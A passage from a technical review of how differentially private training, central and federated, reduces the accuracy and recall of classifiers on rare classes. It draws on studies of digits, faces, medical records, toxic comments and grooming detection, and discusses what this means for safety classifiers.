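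To test this, they trained networks on MNIST with few 8s and no noise, and gave each network only one of the two errors. One network took steps in the unclipped direction but with the clipped length, and classified 93.5% of the 8s and 99.0% of the 2s correctly. The other took steps in the clipped direction but with the unclipped length, and classified 84.1% of the 8s and 96.8% of the 2s correctly.

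Their comparison of private methods gives the most direct evidence that DP-SGD loses more accuracy than the privacy guarantee requires. With 8s making up about 1% of the training data, ordinary training classified 84.3% of them correctly, while DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 5.90$ classified 26.3% correctly. The researchers changed the clipping rule to shrink nearly all gradients in a batch by the same factor, which mostly preserves the direction of their sum. At the same $\varepsilon$, this raised accuracy on the 8s to 65.5%, recovering about two thirds of the loss. Accuracy on the 2s also rose, from 89.0% to 92.0%.

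Misalignment is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment, clipping without noise changed the direction of the gradients but reduced accuracy on the 8s by only four points. With the changed clipping rule, accuracy still fell by 19 points on the 8s, compared with 6 on the 2s. The two MNIST experiments used the same clipping length, noise multiplier and number of passes, but DP-SGD got 77% of the 8s right in one and 26.3% in the other. The networks differed, and the second was worse at recognising 8s even without privacy. Neither figure is a reliable guide to how much accuracy a safety classifier would lose.

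Chen and colleagues also give a reason to expect less bias in practice. They prove that if the gradients are spread symmetrically around their average, clipping keeps the expected step pointing in broadly the right direction, even when it shortens nearly all of them. On two real datasets, the gradients became roughly symmetric soon after training began. This may not help a rare class much, because the gradients can look symmetric overall even if 1% of them point in an unusual direction. Chen and colleagues also list very unequal clusters of gradients among the cases where clipping does harm.

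### Losing the help of the optimiser

Most developers train language models with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. Suppose a parameter that matters for a common class has a typical gradient of 10, and one that matters for a rare class has one of 0.1. Adam scales both to about 1, so the network learns the two classes at similar speeds.

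*On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance* (Tang, Zhiyanov and Lécuyer, 2025) shows how privacy noise stops Adam from helping rare classes. Adam normally offsets class imbalance by dividing each parameter's gradient by an estimate of its usual size. Suppose the gradient for a common class's parameter is a hundred times larger than the gradient for a rare class's parameter. If the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of 100, Adam estimates a usual size of about 100 for both. It then divides both gradients by about 100, so the common class keeps its hundredfold advantage. Clipping does not remove this advantage either, because gradients from the same class point in similar directions, so their sum still grows with the number of examples.

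They tested this with a simple linear model on 8,192 artificial examples in 255 classes. The classes ranged from one with 1,024 examples to 128 with eight each. One version of private Adam subtracted the known variance of the noise before estimating the size of the gradients.

| Examples per class | Private gradient descent | Private Adam | Private Adam, noise variance subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
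| 1,024 | 100% | 93.0% | 87.5% |
| 128 | 0% | 36% | 47% |
| 8 | about 0.5% | about 1.5% | 9.5% |

All three methods used the same noise, but accuracy on the classes with 128 examples ranged from 0% to 47%. The subtraction helped the small classes but hurt the largest one. These accuracies are on the training data, and the researchers generated the inputs independently of the labels, so the model had nothing general to learn. The test shows how fast each method can memorise a class, which is only part of recognising new cases.

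### Two theories of private training in small networks

Two papers from 2026 try to derive the harm to rare or unusual cases mathematically. Both analyse a two-layer network in which only the first layer learns. The inputs are artificial and made of two patches, one containing a feature that identifies the class and the other containing random variation. Both papers also assume that each batch is a fixed share of the dataset, and that the trained network is not perfectly confident in the right answer on any test example.

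Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, study two classes, each with a common feature and a rare one. For a group that makes up a share $\gamma$ of the training data and has a feature of strength $u$, they prove an upper bound on the test loss. The part due to privacy is proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma_n}{\gamma\,\Lambda\,u},$$

where $\sigma_n$ is the size of the privacy noise and $\Lambda$ is a factor that gets smaller as clipping gets more severe. A group can therefore do badly because it is small, because its gradients are long and clipping shortens them more, or because its feature is weak. In a safety classifier, a weak feature might be one worrying sentence in a long and otherwise ordinary conversation.

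Xu and Chen also prove a lower bound on the expected loss, which is stronger evidence than an upper bound because an upper bound only limits how large the loss can be. The privacy part of the lower bound is proportional to $\sigma_n^2/(\gamma u^2)$, so it also grows tenfold when a group's share of the data falls by a factor of ten. But the theorem subtracts a second quantity that also grows with $1/\gamma$ and shrinks only as the dataset grows. If the privacy noise is small, the lower bound can be negative, and therefore uninformative, however rare the group is. The lower bound for a rare group would have to exceed the upper bound for a common group to prove that the rare group does worse. Xu and Chen do not show this, because their results on unequal harm compare upper bounds.

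The loss rises gradually with the noise, but a predicted label changes only when one class's score overtakes another's. In their simulations, accuracy barely changed as the noise increased and then dropped sharply. A team that tests at one privacy budget and finds no drop in recall could therefore find a large drop at a slightly stricter budget.

Zhang and colleagues study unusual examples within a class, which they define as the ones whose random variation an ordinary network relies on most. They state in their abstract that DP-SGD has significantly larger error on these examples than overall, but they prove something weaker. Their main theorem gives one upper bound on the error for all examples and another for the unusual ones, and privacy noise typically raises the second bound faster. The actual errors could be well below both bounds and need not differ in the same way.

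Another of their theorems agrees better with the earlier arithmetic. Like the previous result, it gives only an upper bound, this time on the training loss, and one part of that bound does not shrink with further training. When the noise is set to meet a given $\varepsilon$, that part is inversely proportional to the product of $\varepsilon$ and the number of examples in the class. The size of the rest of the dataset cancels out, as it did in the calculation for a whole run.

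Their experiments support the claim that the main theorem leaves unproved. They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8$, then ranked the test images by how much each contributed to the variety within its class. Accuracy was almost the same on the most and least unusual images without privacy, but clearly lower on the most unusual ones with DP-SGD. The classes in both datasets are about equal in size, so the difference cannot come from some classes being rare. A crisis classifier could likewise be trained on many suicidal messages and still miss those phrased in unusual ways.

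## Measured losses on rare classes, from images to toxic text

Experiments on digits and artificial data show how private training harms rare classes, but they do not measure how much recall a classifier of real text or medical records would lose. Evidence on more realistic data begins in 2019, when Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested DP-SGD on faces, tweets and wildlife photographs. In each test, they trained networks with and without DP-SGD on data in which some groups were scarce, then compared the networks' accuracy on each group.

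### Faces, tweets and species

The face experiment used a network pretrained on ImageNet and retrained it to tell men from women. The training set contained 29,500 pictures of people with lighter skin and 500 of people with darker skin. Private training, at an $\varepsilon$ below 10, reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned group. The size of the difference is uncertain because the test set had the same proportions as the training set, so only about 83 of its 5,000 faces were darker-skinned. If the network got 80% of those right, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way. The two groups also came from different photo collections, so the private network may have done worse on the darker-skinned group partly because of the rarer collection's style of picture.

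They also trained networks to estimate age from 60,000 faces, and measured accuracy in 72 groups defined by age, gender and skin colour. The private network tended to be less accurate on the smaller groups. Accuracy fell most for the groups on which the ordinary network already did badly.

In the tweet experiment, networks classified 60,000 posts in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English as positive or negative. At $\varepsilon = 3.87$ and $\varepsilon = 8.99$, the private networks learned the common dialect almost perfectly but did much worse than the ordinary network on the rare one. Private training had failed to match ordinary training after two days on the original tweets, so the researchers made the task easier by adding a special emoji to about 90% of them. The emoji indicated both sentiment and dialect, so a network could do well by learning four symbols.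 The two for African-American English would have appeared in roughly 450 training tweets each, and the private networks apparently still didn't learn them well. The experiment is therefore better evidence about rare signals, even obvious ones, than about dialect.

The wildlife test comes closest to a classifier with categories of very different sizes. A network sorted 60,000 photographs into eight groups of plants and animals, ranging from 20,574 pictures of birds to 1,119 of ray-finned fish. At $\varepsilon = 4.67$, the private network almost matched the ordinary one on the large classes but did significantly worse on the small ones. Memory limits forced the researchers to use batches of 32 pictures, so an average batch held 11 birds and 0.6 ray-finned fish. To simplify training, they had also dropped the six rarest of the original 14 classes, which would have been the most informative about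 very rare harms.

Reptiles were an exception, a relatively small class that both networks recognised well. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov do not explain this, but the network had already learned from ImageNet, which includes dozens of kinds of snake, lizard and turtle. If that is the reason, a small class can avoid the loss in accuracy when public data cover it well. Another possible reason is that reptiles look unlike the other seven classes.

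Later work with pretrained models measured the same pattern. Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, retrained a network to recognise blond hair in about 163,000 photographs of celebrities, only 1,387 of which showed blond men. Private training at $\varepsilon = 9.5$ lowered overall accuracy from 95.4% to 94.3%. The accuracy gap between the best and worst of four groups, defined by hair colour and gender, grew from 56 points to 75. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the worst group, presumably the blond men, had an accuracy of at most 44% without private training and at most 25% with it. For blond men, accuracy equals recall, because all of them are blond.

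Making the guarantee stricter hardly changed the gap, which was 77 points at $\varepsilon = 0.99$. Most of the damage came from switching to private training at a loose budget. The effect was smaller in text. Hansen and colleagues trained a small language model to sort blog posts into two topics and compared groups of authors by age and gender. At $\varepsilon = 9.25$, the overall F1 score fell from 0.70 to 0.66 and the gap between groups rose from 0.11 to 0.15.

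They repeated both tests with a training method that concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest error. With this method and $\varepsilon = 9.5$, the gap on the celebrity pictures shrank to 4 points, while overall accuracy fell to 89.9%. The large loss on the rare group was therefore avoidable at that privacy budget, although the method requires a group label for each training picture.

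### The same groups in digits and census records

Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, repeated the 2019 experiment on handwritten digits, with only 500 images of the digit 8. At $\varepsilon = 6.55$, private training lowered accuracy from 99.0% to 92.0% on the common digit 2 and from 92.9% to 24.9% on the 8s. When all the digits had about 6,000 images, accuracy fell 7 points on the 8s and 9 on the 2s, so the 68-point loss on the 8s came from their scarcity, not from their being hard to read.

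However, 0.68 is a poor guide to the loss caused by privacy. Xu and colleagues also varied the clipping length while keeping $\varepsilon$ the same.

| Clipping length | Accuracy lost on the 2s (points) | Accuracy lost on the 8s (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 68.1 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 20.1 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 11.0 |

When nearly every gradient is longer than the clipping limit, raising the limit mainly makes each training step larger. Raising the learning rate does the same, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov observed. They used a learning rate of 0.05, and their private network classified 77% of the 8s correctly. Xu and colleagues used 0.01 and got 25%, but got about 82% with a clipping limit five times as large. The two papers probably disagree mostly because of step size, and most of the 68-point loss probably occurred because the network had not finished learning.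 Even with the best setting in the table, the rare digit lost more than seven times as much accuracy as the common one.

On census records, the smaller group did not consistently lose more. Xu and colleagues trained logistic regressions on the American Adult data and a Dutch census to predict whether people were in the higher income class, then compared the results for men and women.

| Training data | ε | Accuracy lost, men (points) | Accuracy lost, women (points) |
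|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: 30,527 men, 14,695 women | 3.1 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| Adult: 14,000 of each | 3.99 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| Dutch: about 30,000 of each | 2.66 | 15.3 | 4.7 |
| Dutch: 30,000 men, 10,000 women | 3.29 | 8.6 | 24.0 |

(The sizes are for the whole datasets, of which 80% went into training.)

In the Adult data, men were the majority but still lost more accuracy under private training than women did. In the Dutch data, men lost more when the groups were equal in size, but women lost far more after the researchers removed two thirds of the women. Xu and colleagues attribute a group's larger loss to longer gradients, which can result from the group's small size but also have other causes.

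The Adult result may have a simpler explanation. About 69% of the men and 89% of the women in the data are in the lower income class, and the private model's accuracies were 68.7% and 88.4%. A program that put everyone in the lower class would score about the same. If the private model did roughly that, its recall on high earners was close to zero, and men lost more accuracy only because more of them were high earners. On this reading, the experiment is not evidence that privacy spares minorities, because the classifier stopped detecting its less common class while overall accuracy fell by only six points, from 81% to 75%.

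In the Dutch data with fewer women, the private model's accuracy on women fell to about 47%, worse than random guessing. The training set included thousands of women, so noise alone does not explain the drop. The model had probably learned a pattern that held for the men and applied it to everyone.

De Oliveira and colleagues argued in 2023 that private training need not widen gaps between groups if developers choose the training settings for the private model instead of copying them from an ordinary one. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues retested this claim on a larger scale in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), using six datasets at $\varepsilon = 5$ and up to 384 combinations of settings for each. With copied settings, the accuracy gap widened significantly on four of the six datasets: the Adult data, the Compas re-arrest records, the celebrity faces and the digits with few 8s.

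Tuning the private model's settings raised its overall accuracy on every dataset. It also narrowed the gap on the Adult and Compas data, but the private model became as even as the ordinary one only on Compas. The gap did not narrow significantly on the faces or the digits. Those two image tasks each have a scarce group (people wearing glasses and the digit 8), so they are probably more relevant to rare harms than the datasets where the gap narrowed. Demelius and colleagues did not count the privacy loss from trying so many settings.

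They found that the results depended as much on the measure as on the data. On the Adult data, private training widened the gap in accuracy but not in AUC. This fits the suspicion that the Adult accuracies mostly reflect how many men and women have high incomes. On a set of employment records, private training widened the gap in AUC but not in accuracy. In one comparison on the Compas data, they could not calculate precision because a model predicted that nobody would be re-arrested.

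### Hospital records and chest X-rays

Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020), in *Chasing Your Long Tails*, carried out the most detailed early test on medical data. They used records of 21,877 intensive-care stays to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care, whether the stay would exceed three days, and whether the patient would need a drug to raise blood pressure. They also trained a large image network to recognise 14 findings, such as hernia and fluid in the lungs, in 112,120 chest X-rays.

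The researchers trained each model without privacy protection, with a tiny amount of noise, and with a standard amount. The table gives the AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5. With the tiny amount of noise, $\varepsilon$ was between about 159,000 and 60 million, which is too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

| Task and model | No privacy | Tiny noise | Standard noise (ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
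| Death, logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.60 (3.54) |
| Death, neural network | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.53 (2.65) |
| Long stay, logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.60 (3.54) |
| Long stay, neural network | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 (2.65) |
| Blood-pressure drug, logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.77 (0.94) |
| Blood-pressure drug, neural network | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.68 (0.66) |
| X-ray findings, neural network | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.49 (0.84) |

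Deaths were uncommon in these records, whereas long and short stays were about equally frequent. The two tasks used the same patients, kinds of model and $\varepsilon$, so they make a fair comparison. Private training removed 69% of the logistic regression's advantage over guessing for deaths and 47% for long stays. For the neural network, the figures were 90% and 35%. The tasks differ in other ways too, but this is some of the best evidence from real records that private training reduces predictive performance more when the outcome is rare.

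The same table shows that model size matters. With private training, the simple model kept some ability to rank patients by their risk of death, but the neural network lost almost all of it, even though it had been nearly as good without privacy. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that neural networks depend more on memorising unusual cases, and that clipping distorts their training more because they have more parameters.

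The X-ray result is weak evidence about privacy, even though it looks like the most dramatic failure. The AUC had already fallen to 0.51 at an $\varepsilon$ of about 174,000, which gives no real protection, so the training method or its settings must have caused the failure, not the privacy guarantee. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude from the X-rays that a larger dataset does not reduce the performance lost to privacy, but this does not follow if training had already failed without real protection.

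Rare findings are not always difficult to detect. The X-ray model trained without privacy did best on hernia, with an AUC of 0.98, although hernia is the rarest of the 14 findings and appears in about 200 of the images. With private training, none of the 14 had an average AUC above 0.54.

### Why the hospital study found no group gap

Suriyakumar and colleagues expected private training to reduce the model's performance more for Black patients than for white patients in the hospital records. In the X-rays, they compared men with women. They measured gaps in AUC, recall, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared and the share of patients flagged. Privacy had little effect on any of these gaps.

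Their explanation is that the models had become too poor for a gap to show. A model that ranks everyone at random has an AUC of about 0.5 for both Black and white patients. A crisis classifier that missed every crisis would also have equal recall for all groups. This explanation fits the results for the X-rays and for the neural network that predicted deaths. It fits less well for the blood-pressure drug, where the logistic regression still had an AUC of 0.77. In that case there may have been no gap, or too few Black patients to detect one.

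To look beyond these averages, the researchers used influence functions, which estimate how much one or more training patients raised or lowered the model's error on a particular test patient. They did this only for the logistic regression that predicted deaths, because the method assumes a simple model. Positive values mean that the training patients lowered the error.

When the model was trained without privacy, the training patients who had died improved its predictions, with an average influence of 2.28, compared with −1.07 for the survivors. At $\varepsilon = 3.54$, the averages were 0.04 and −0.14. Private training had therefore removed almost all the benefit of the rare cases, as one would expect if clipping and noise hide their gradients.

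The researchers also report that the survivors became the most helpful group, and that white patients replaced Black patients as the most helpful group for predictions about Black patients. The averages do not support this. For Black test patients under private training, the average influence was 0.12 for Black training patients and −0.40 for white ones. The claim presumably rests on the largest individual effects, which a bigger group is more likely to produce. Influence also varied widely between test patients, with a standard deviation of 4.10 for the white group. The loss of help from the patients who died is the more convincing finding.

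Results on skin-lesion photographs are also discouraging. *Steps Adaptive Decay DPSGD* (2025) cites an earlier test of DP-SGD on HAM10000, a collection in which some kinds of lesion are much rarer than others. The Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, was 0.16 at $\varepsilon = 1$, 0.37 at $\varepsilon = 8$ and 0.43 at $\varepsilon = 20$. Because each score covers all the lesions, it doesn't show whether performance fell most on the rare kinds or the dangerous ones.

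### Toxic comments and hate speech

The closest evidence on safety classifiers comes from Islam, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?* They trained the last layers of BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, to recognise toxic comments, updating 7.6 million of its 109 million parameters. They trained models without differential privacy and at five privacy budgets from $\varepsilon = 9$ to $\varepsilon = 0.5$, with three runs each.

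One dataset was Jigsaw Unintended Bias, also known as Civil Comments. Its training set had 72,167 toxic and 144,334 harmless comments, and 8% of its test comments were toxic. The other was a University of California, Berkeley collection of social media comments, with 7,618 training examples of hate speech and 19,376 of other speech.

| | No privacy | ε = 9 | ε = 3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
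| Jigsaw: recall | 80.9% | 76.8% | 75.1% | 64.2% |
| Jigsaw: false-positive rate | 8.0% | 10.2% | 10.5% | 11.1% |
| Jigsaw: AUC | 0.946 | 0.920 | 0.913 | 0.872 |
| Berkeley: recall | 62.3% | 46.9% | 44.3% | 37.1% |
| Berkeley: false-positive rate | 12.0% | 8.6% | 7.9% | 6.9% |
| Berkeley: AUC | 0.855 | 0.813 | 0.814 | 0.790 |

Accuracy fell from 91.1% to 87.0% on Jigsaw and from 80.7% to 77.2% on Berkeley, much less than recall did. On Jigsaw, a program that flagged nothing would have been 92% accurate, higher than any of the models.

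Private training made the Jigsaw classifier worse in both respects, since it caught fewer toxic comments and flagged more harmless ones. On the Berkeley data it flagged less of everything, so some of the lost recall might come back with a lower threshold. (The paper's text says that the Berkeley false-positive rate rose, but its own table shows a fall.)

Islam and colleagues did not compare the models at equal false-positive rates, but one can estimate the result. Suppose the scores of toxic and harmless comments follow two bell curves of the same width, and let $d$ be the distance between their centres, measured in widths. Then

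$$d = \Phi^{-1}(\text{recall}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false-positive rate}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At any other false-positive rate $f$, recall would be $\Phi(d + \Phi^{-1}(f))$. This simple model predicts the AUCs without privacy, at $\varepsilon = 9$ and at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ to within 0.01, so it is probably adequate near the thresholds that the researchers used.

| Estimated recall | No privacy | ε = 9 | ε = 0.5 |
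|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, 8% of harmless comments flagged | 81% | 72% | 57% |
| Jigsaw, 1% flagged | 48% | 37% | 23% |
| Berkeley, 12% flagged | 62% | 55% | 49% |

At $\varepsilon = 9$, the reported loss of recall was 4 points on Jigsaw and 15 on Berkeley, but at equal false-positive rates the loss is about 8 points on each. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, about half of the 25-point loss on Berkeley comes from the shifted threshold. Estimates for a 1% false-positive rate are rougher because they depend on the far ends of the curves, but a service that scans all its traffic would need a rate of 1% or lower.

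The 8-point loss may be larger than careful private training would cause today. The batches held only 64 comments, which is very small for private training of language models. The paper describes one learning rate for all the models, with no separate search for the private ones. BERT is also old and small, and more heavily pretrained models might depend less on the private examples. On the other hand, neither dataset includes a truly rare harm, since even the smaller one had thousands of examples of hate speech.

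### Identity groups in place of harm categories

Islam and colleagues broke down their results by the group a comment mentions (men, women, transgender people, and white, Black and Asian people), but not by kind or severity of harm. One of their measures was the AUC among comments that mention a given group. If scarcity drove the losses, this AUC should have fallen most for the groups mentioned in the fewest comments. The table shows how much it fell between ordinary training and $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

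| Group mentioned | Jigsaw training comments | Fall in AUC | Berkeley training comments | Fall in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7,589 | 0.079 | 7,157 | 0.067 |
| Men | 6,562 | 0.097 | 3,157 | 0.081 |
| White people | 5,119 | 0.063 | 2,337 | 0.057 |
| Black people | 3,270 | 0.081 | 3,671 | 0.036 |
| Asian people | 640 | 0.016 | 1,038 | 0.069 |
| Transgender people | 445 | 0.008 | 1,126 | 0.033 |

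The two smallest groups had the smallest losses on Jigsaw, while Berkeley shows no clear relation between group size and loss. The small groups' figures are unreliable, since the Jigsaw test set had only 21 toxic comments mentioning Asian people and 26 mentioning transgender people. Still, neither dataset suggests that small identity groups had the largest losses. One reason may be that insults often use the same wording whatever group they target, so the classifier can learn to recognise them from comments about other groups. It could not learn a rare kind of harm with its own vocabulary in this way.

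The researchers conclude that differential privacy makes the classifiers 4 to 11% more biased against several groups. Most of that increase comes from a general decline in AUC, which fell by 0.074 for all comments on Jigsaw and 0.065 on Berkeley. The average fall across the six groups was 0.057 on both. Some gaps between groups grew and others shrank. On Jigsaw, the gap in AUC between comments about white people and comments about Asian people rose from 0.089 to 0.136. The gap between comments about men and comments about transgender people fell from 0.098 to 0.010.

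Bias generally fell at strict privacy budgets by another common measure, equality of odds, which compares recall and false-positive rates between comments that mention a group and those that do not. Islam and colleagues attribute this to recall falling for every group until the values were closer together, a milder version of what happened in the hospital study. A company that reported only this measure could present a classifier as fairer even though it misses more abuse.

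### Missing tests on severe harms

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no test that reports recall by severity for a differentially private guard model or a private detector of self-harm or abuse. Hughes and colleagues studied the right kind of classifier but did not train it privately. *Privacy-Preserving Online Content Moderation* (2022) uses differential privacy in training a model to detect harmful posts, but the training is federated across users' devices.

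In the closest work on suicide, *Private Synthetic Text Generation with Diffusion Models*, Ochs and Habernal (2024) trained text generators with differential privacy on several datasets, including a collection of about 54,000 Reddit posts on mental health and suicidal thoughts. They then trained classifiers on the generated posts. Each post's label is the forum it came from, which doesn't measure how much danger the writer was in, and the five forums are fairly equal in size. The data also lack author names, so the stated $\varepsilon$ applies to single posts rather than to people.

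A more direct test is possible with existing data. The Berkeley collection rates comments on an eight-level scale, from speech opposing hatred to calls for genocide. Islam and colleagues reduced this to a yes-or-no label and dropped the annotations marked as unclear. Training on the same comments and reporting recall at each level, at a fixed false-positive rate, would show whether a privately trained model misses more of the most extreme speech. The Jigsaw data have too few comments labelled as severely toxic for the same test.

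## Federated training when few users hold an example

A team with all its data in one place can count its crisis messages, check their labels and put some of them in every batch. In federated training, the server does not know which devices hold a crisis message, and most devices hold none. This makes a rare harm harder to learn even without privacy noise, so a federated system with differential privacy can fail to learn it because of the scattered data, the noise or both.

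### One relevant user in 10,000

Suppose a chat service has a million users, 100 of whom have had a conversation that shows a particular danger. For each round of federated averaging, the server picks 1,000 users at random, so one of the 100 takes part in about one round in ten. That user's device clips its update to a maximum length $S$, and the server averages the update with 999 others, so the update moves the shared model by at most $S/1{,}000$. The other 999 devices have trained only on harmless conversations, and their updates mostly train the model not to flag anything. After 1,000 rounds, about 37 of the 100 users will not have taken part at all.

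Central training with batches of 1,000 messages would dilute a rare message just as much, but the team could choose batches with more crisis messages. User-level clipping adds another disadvantage because a crisis conversation has to share the permitted update length with everything else the user wrote.

Now suppose the server adds user-level noise to the sum of the updates, with a standard deviation of $S$ in every direction. When one of the 100 users takes part, the noise in any direction is typically as large as that user's maximum contribution. In the other nine rounds out of ten, the sum contains noise but no information about the danger. Over 1,000 rounds, these users would send about 100 updates. If these all pointed the same way, they would add up to at most $100S$, against noise of about $32S$. The model could then learn to recognise the danger, but real updates differ and the useful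 direction changes during training, so a ratio of about three leaves little margin.

A service with 100,000 users and 10 relevant ones would have the same ratio at the same noise level, but each user would take part ten times as often, so the privacy guarantee would be weaker. As in central training, the result depends roughly on the number of rare contributors times $\varepsilon$, though the contributors here are people rather than messages.

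Phones do not take part at random, because they usually join only when idle, charging and on Wi-Fi. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes training models for Google's keyboard with a method whose privacy guarantee does not require uniform sampling. However, people whose phones rarely meet the conditions for joining still contribute little to the training.

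The server may also be unable to see individual updates. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), Google's keyboard combines federated learning and differential privacy with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates. In a common version, each pair of phones shares a random number for every parameter, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each resulting update looks random, but the random numbers cancel when the updates are summed.

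Secure aggregation leaves the sum of the updates unchanged, so it does not itself make a rare harm harder to learn. But it prevents the operator from finding the device whose update carried information about a danger and selecting it for more rounds. The operator also cannot check whether an unusual update came from a real crisis, a wrong label or an attacker.

Hiding the updates is worthwhile because they can reveal what is in a client's data. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data* (2026) describes an attack that uses how much each model parameter changed to guess which traffic sign is most common in a client's data. The attack was most accurate for clients with few kinds of sign. A phone with one crisis conversation among hundreds of ordinary ones would probably be harder to identify.

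### Uneven data without privacy noise

*You Are Your Own Best Teacher* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy federated training loses when classes are spread unevenly across clients. The experiments used CIFAR-10, whose classes are equal in size, and added no noise. A network trained on all the pictures in one place was 90.0% accurate. Federated averaging was 72.5% accurate when the pictures were spread unevenly across clients, and 60.8% accurate when the spread was more uneven still. Each client trains repeatedly on the few classes it has, so its model drifts towards predicting only those.

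Spreading data unevenly across clients can reduce performance more for classes that are already harder to recognise. *SafeLM* (2026) reports results for network traffic classifiers trained across 50 clients. Moving from an even to a very uneven spread lowered the F1 score from 0.989 to 0.971 for harmless traffic, and from 0.927 to 0.854 for bot traffic.

*Resource-Adaptive Federated Text Generation with Differential Privacy* (2026) measured how missing classes and privacy noise each affect a classifier of star ratings. It trained a text generator across clients, then trained the classifier on the generated reviews. When the participating clients held reviews with one, three and five stars, F1 was 0.617 without noise and 0.574 at $\varepsilon = 8$. When they held no reviews with one of those ratings, F1 without noise was between 0.40 and 0.54. The missing class therefore lowered F1 by about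 two to five times as much as the privacy noise did.

Noise can leave a classifier almost unable to recognize a class it already recognized poorly, even when the federation stays the same. *Feature Suppression and Differential Privacy for Residential Traffic Classification* (2026) compares classifiers trained across two homes. In one home, DP-SGD lowered F1 for social-network traffic from 0.247 to 0.007, while F1 for web traffic stayed at about 0.94. The comparison used only one DP-SGD configuration, so tuning might have reduced the drop.

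### Common words in the Reddit experiment

In 2019, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested how private federated training affects uncommon language. They trained a model to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users, with 100 users in each round. The ordinary model reached 18.3% accuracy after 1,000 rounds, and two private models passed 18% after 2,000 and 3,000 rounds. Despite nearly equal accuracy, the private models used a smaller vocabulary and tended to predict extremely common words.

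The researchers' explanation is similar to the one they gave for the loss on rare digits. The shared model learns the most popular words first, so people who use less common words send larger updates, which clipping and noise weaken. Overall accuracy barely falls because popular words account for most of the correct predictions.

The private model did worse than the ordinary one for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, about as well for users with larger vocabularies, and much better for users with very small ones. These results only partly support the claim in the paper's introduction that accuracy falls most for users with bigger vocabularies. Users with very small vocabularies mostly posted emojis and symbols, which the researchers had replaced with a single placeholder, so the next "word" was easy to guess.

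The private models also offered almost no privacy. By the paper's formula, the noise had a standard deviation of about 1% of one user's largest possible contribution, which puts $\varepsilon$ at least in the thousands. Over the model's 10 million parameters, even this noise had a length of about 3, compared with a maximum of 10 for the average update. A meaningful guarantee with 100 users per round would have required roughly a hundred times as much noise. McMahan and colleagues had used about 5,000 users per round for the same kind of task, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov lacked the computing power to do the same.

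### Harmful tweets, hate speech and grooming

Three studies combine federated learning and differential privacy to detect harmful text. *Privacy-Preserving Online Content Moderation* (2022) reports a simulation with abusive and hateful tweets. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning for Hate Speech Detection* (de Souza Bueno Júnior, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences that native speakers wrote in Afrikaans and Russian. *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators Through Federated Learning* (Chehbouni, De Cock and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained to recognise adults grooming children in online chats.

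| | Tweets | Hate speech | Grooming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 628 | 8 | 10,000 |
| Private data per client | 100 tweets, half harmful | 50 sentences, half hateful | Mostly harmless chats only |
| Who or what the guarantee protects | A user | A sentence | A user |
| Score without differential privacy | AUC 85% | F1 0.725 | Recall 85% |
| Score with differential privacy | AUC 75% (ε = 3), 80% (ε = 5) | F1 0.542 (ε = 5) | Recall 86% (ε = 1) |
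| Results for separate kinds of harm | No | No | Only one kind tested |

The tweet study merged abuse and hate speech into a single "harmful" class, although hate speech was much rarer (5.8% of tweets, compared with 31.6% for abuse). It also gave every client equal numbers of harmful and harmless tweets, whereas harmful tweets would be scarce on a real service. At $\varepsilon = 1.5$ the AUC fell by about 20%, and with stricter privacy guarantees training became unstable.

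The study reports recall on harmful tweets only for training without differential privacy. When 10% of each client's tweets were harmful, recall was 50% and precision 82%. When half were harmful, recall rose to 77% but precision fell to 40%. Given that 8% of the test tweets were harmful, the false-positive rate must have risen from about 1% to 10%. The classifier may therefore have caught more harmful tweets mainly because it flagged more tweets overall.

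The AUCs in that comparison, 74% and 83%, are each almost exactly the average of recall and the share of harmless tweets cleared. This suggests the researchers calculated AUC from the final labels instead of the scores. If they did the same for the private models, the losses in the table could partly come from threshold shifts.

In the hate-speech study, each client ran DP-SGD on its own 50 sentences, one sentence at a time, the least favourable batch size. *Federated Learning With Individualized Privacy Through Client Sampling* (2025) states that differential privacy reduces performance more in federated than in central training because client datasets are small. Clients with only 10 or 20 sentences produced a classifier slightly worse than the untrained one. XLM-RoBERTa Base, the best model without privacy, fell from an F1 of 0.847 to 0.327 with it.

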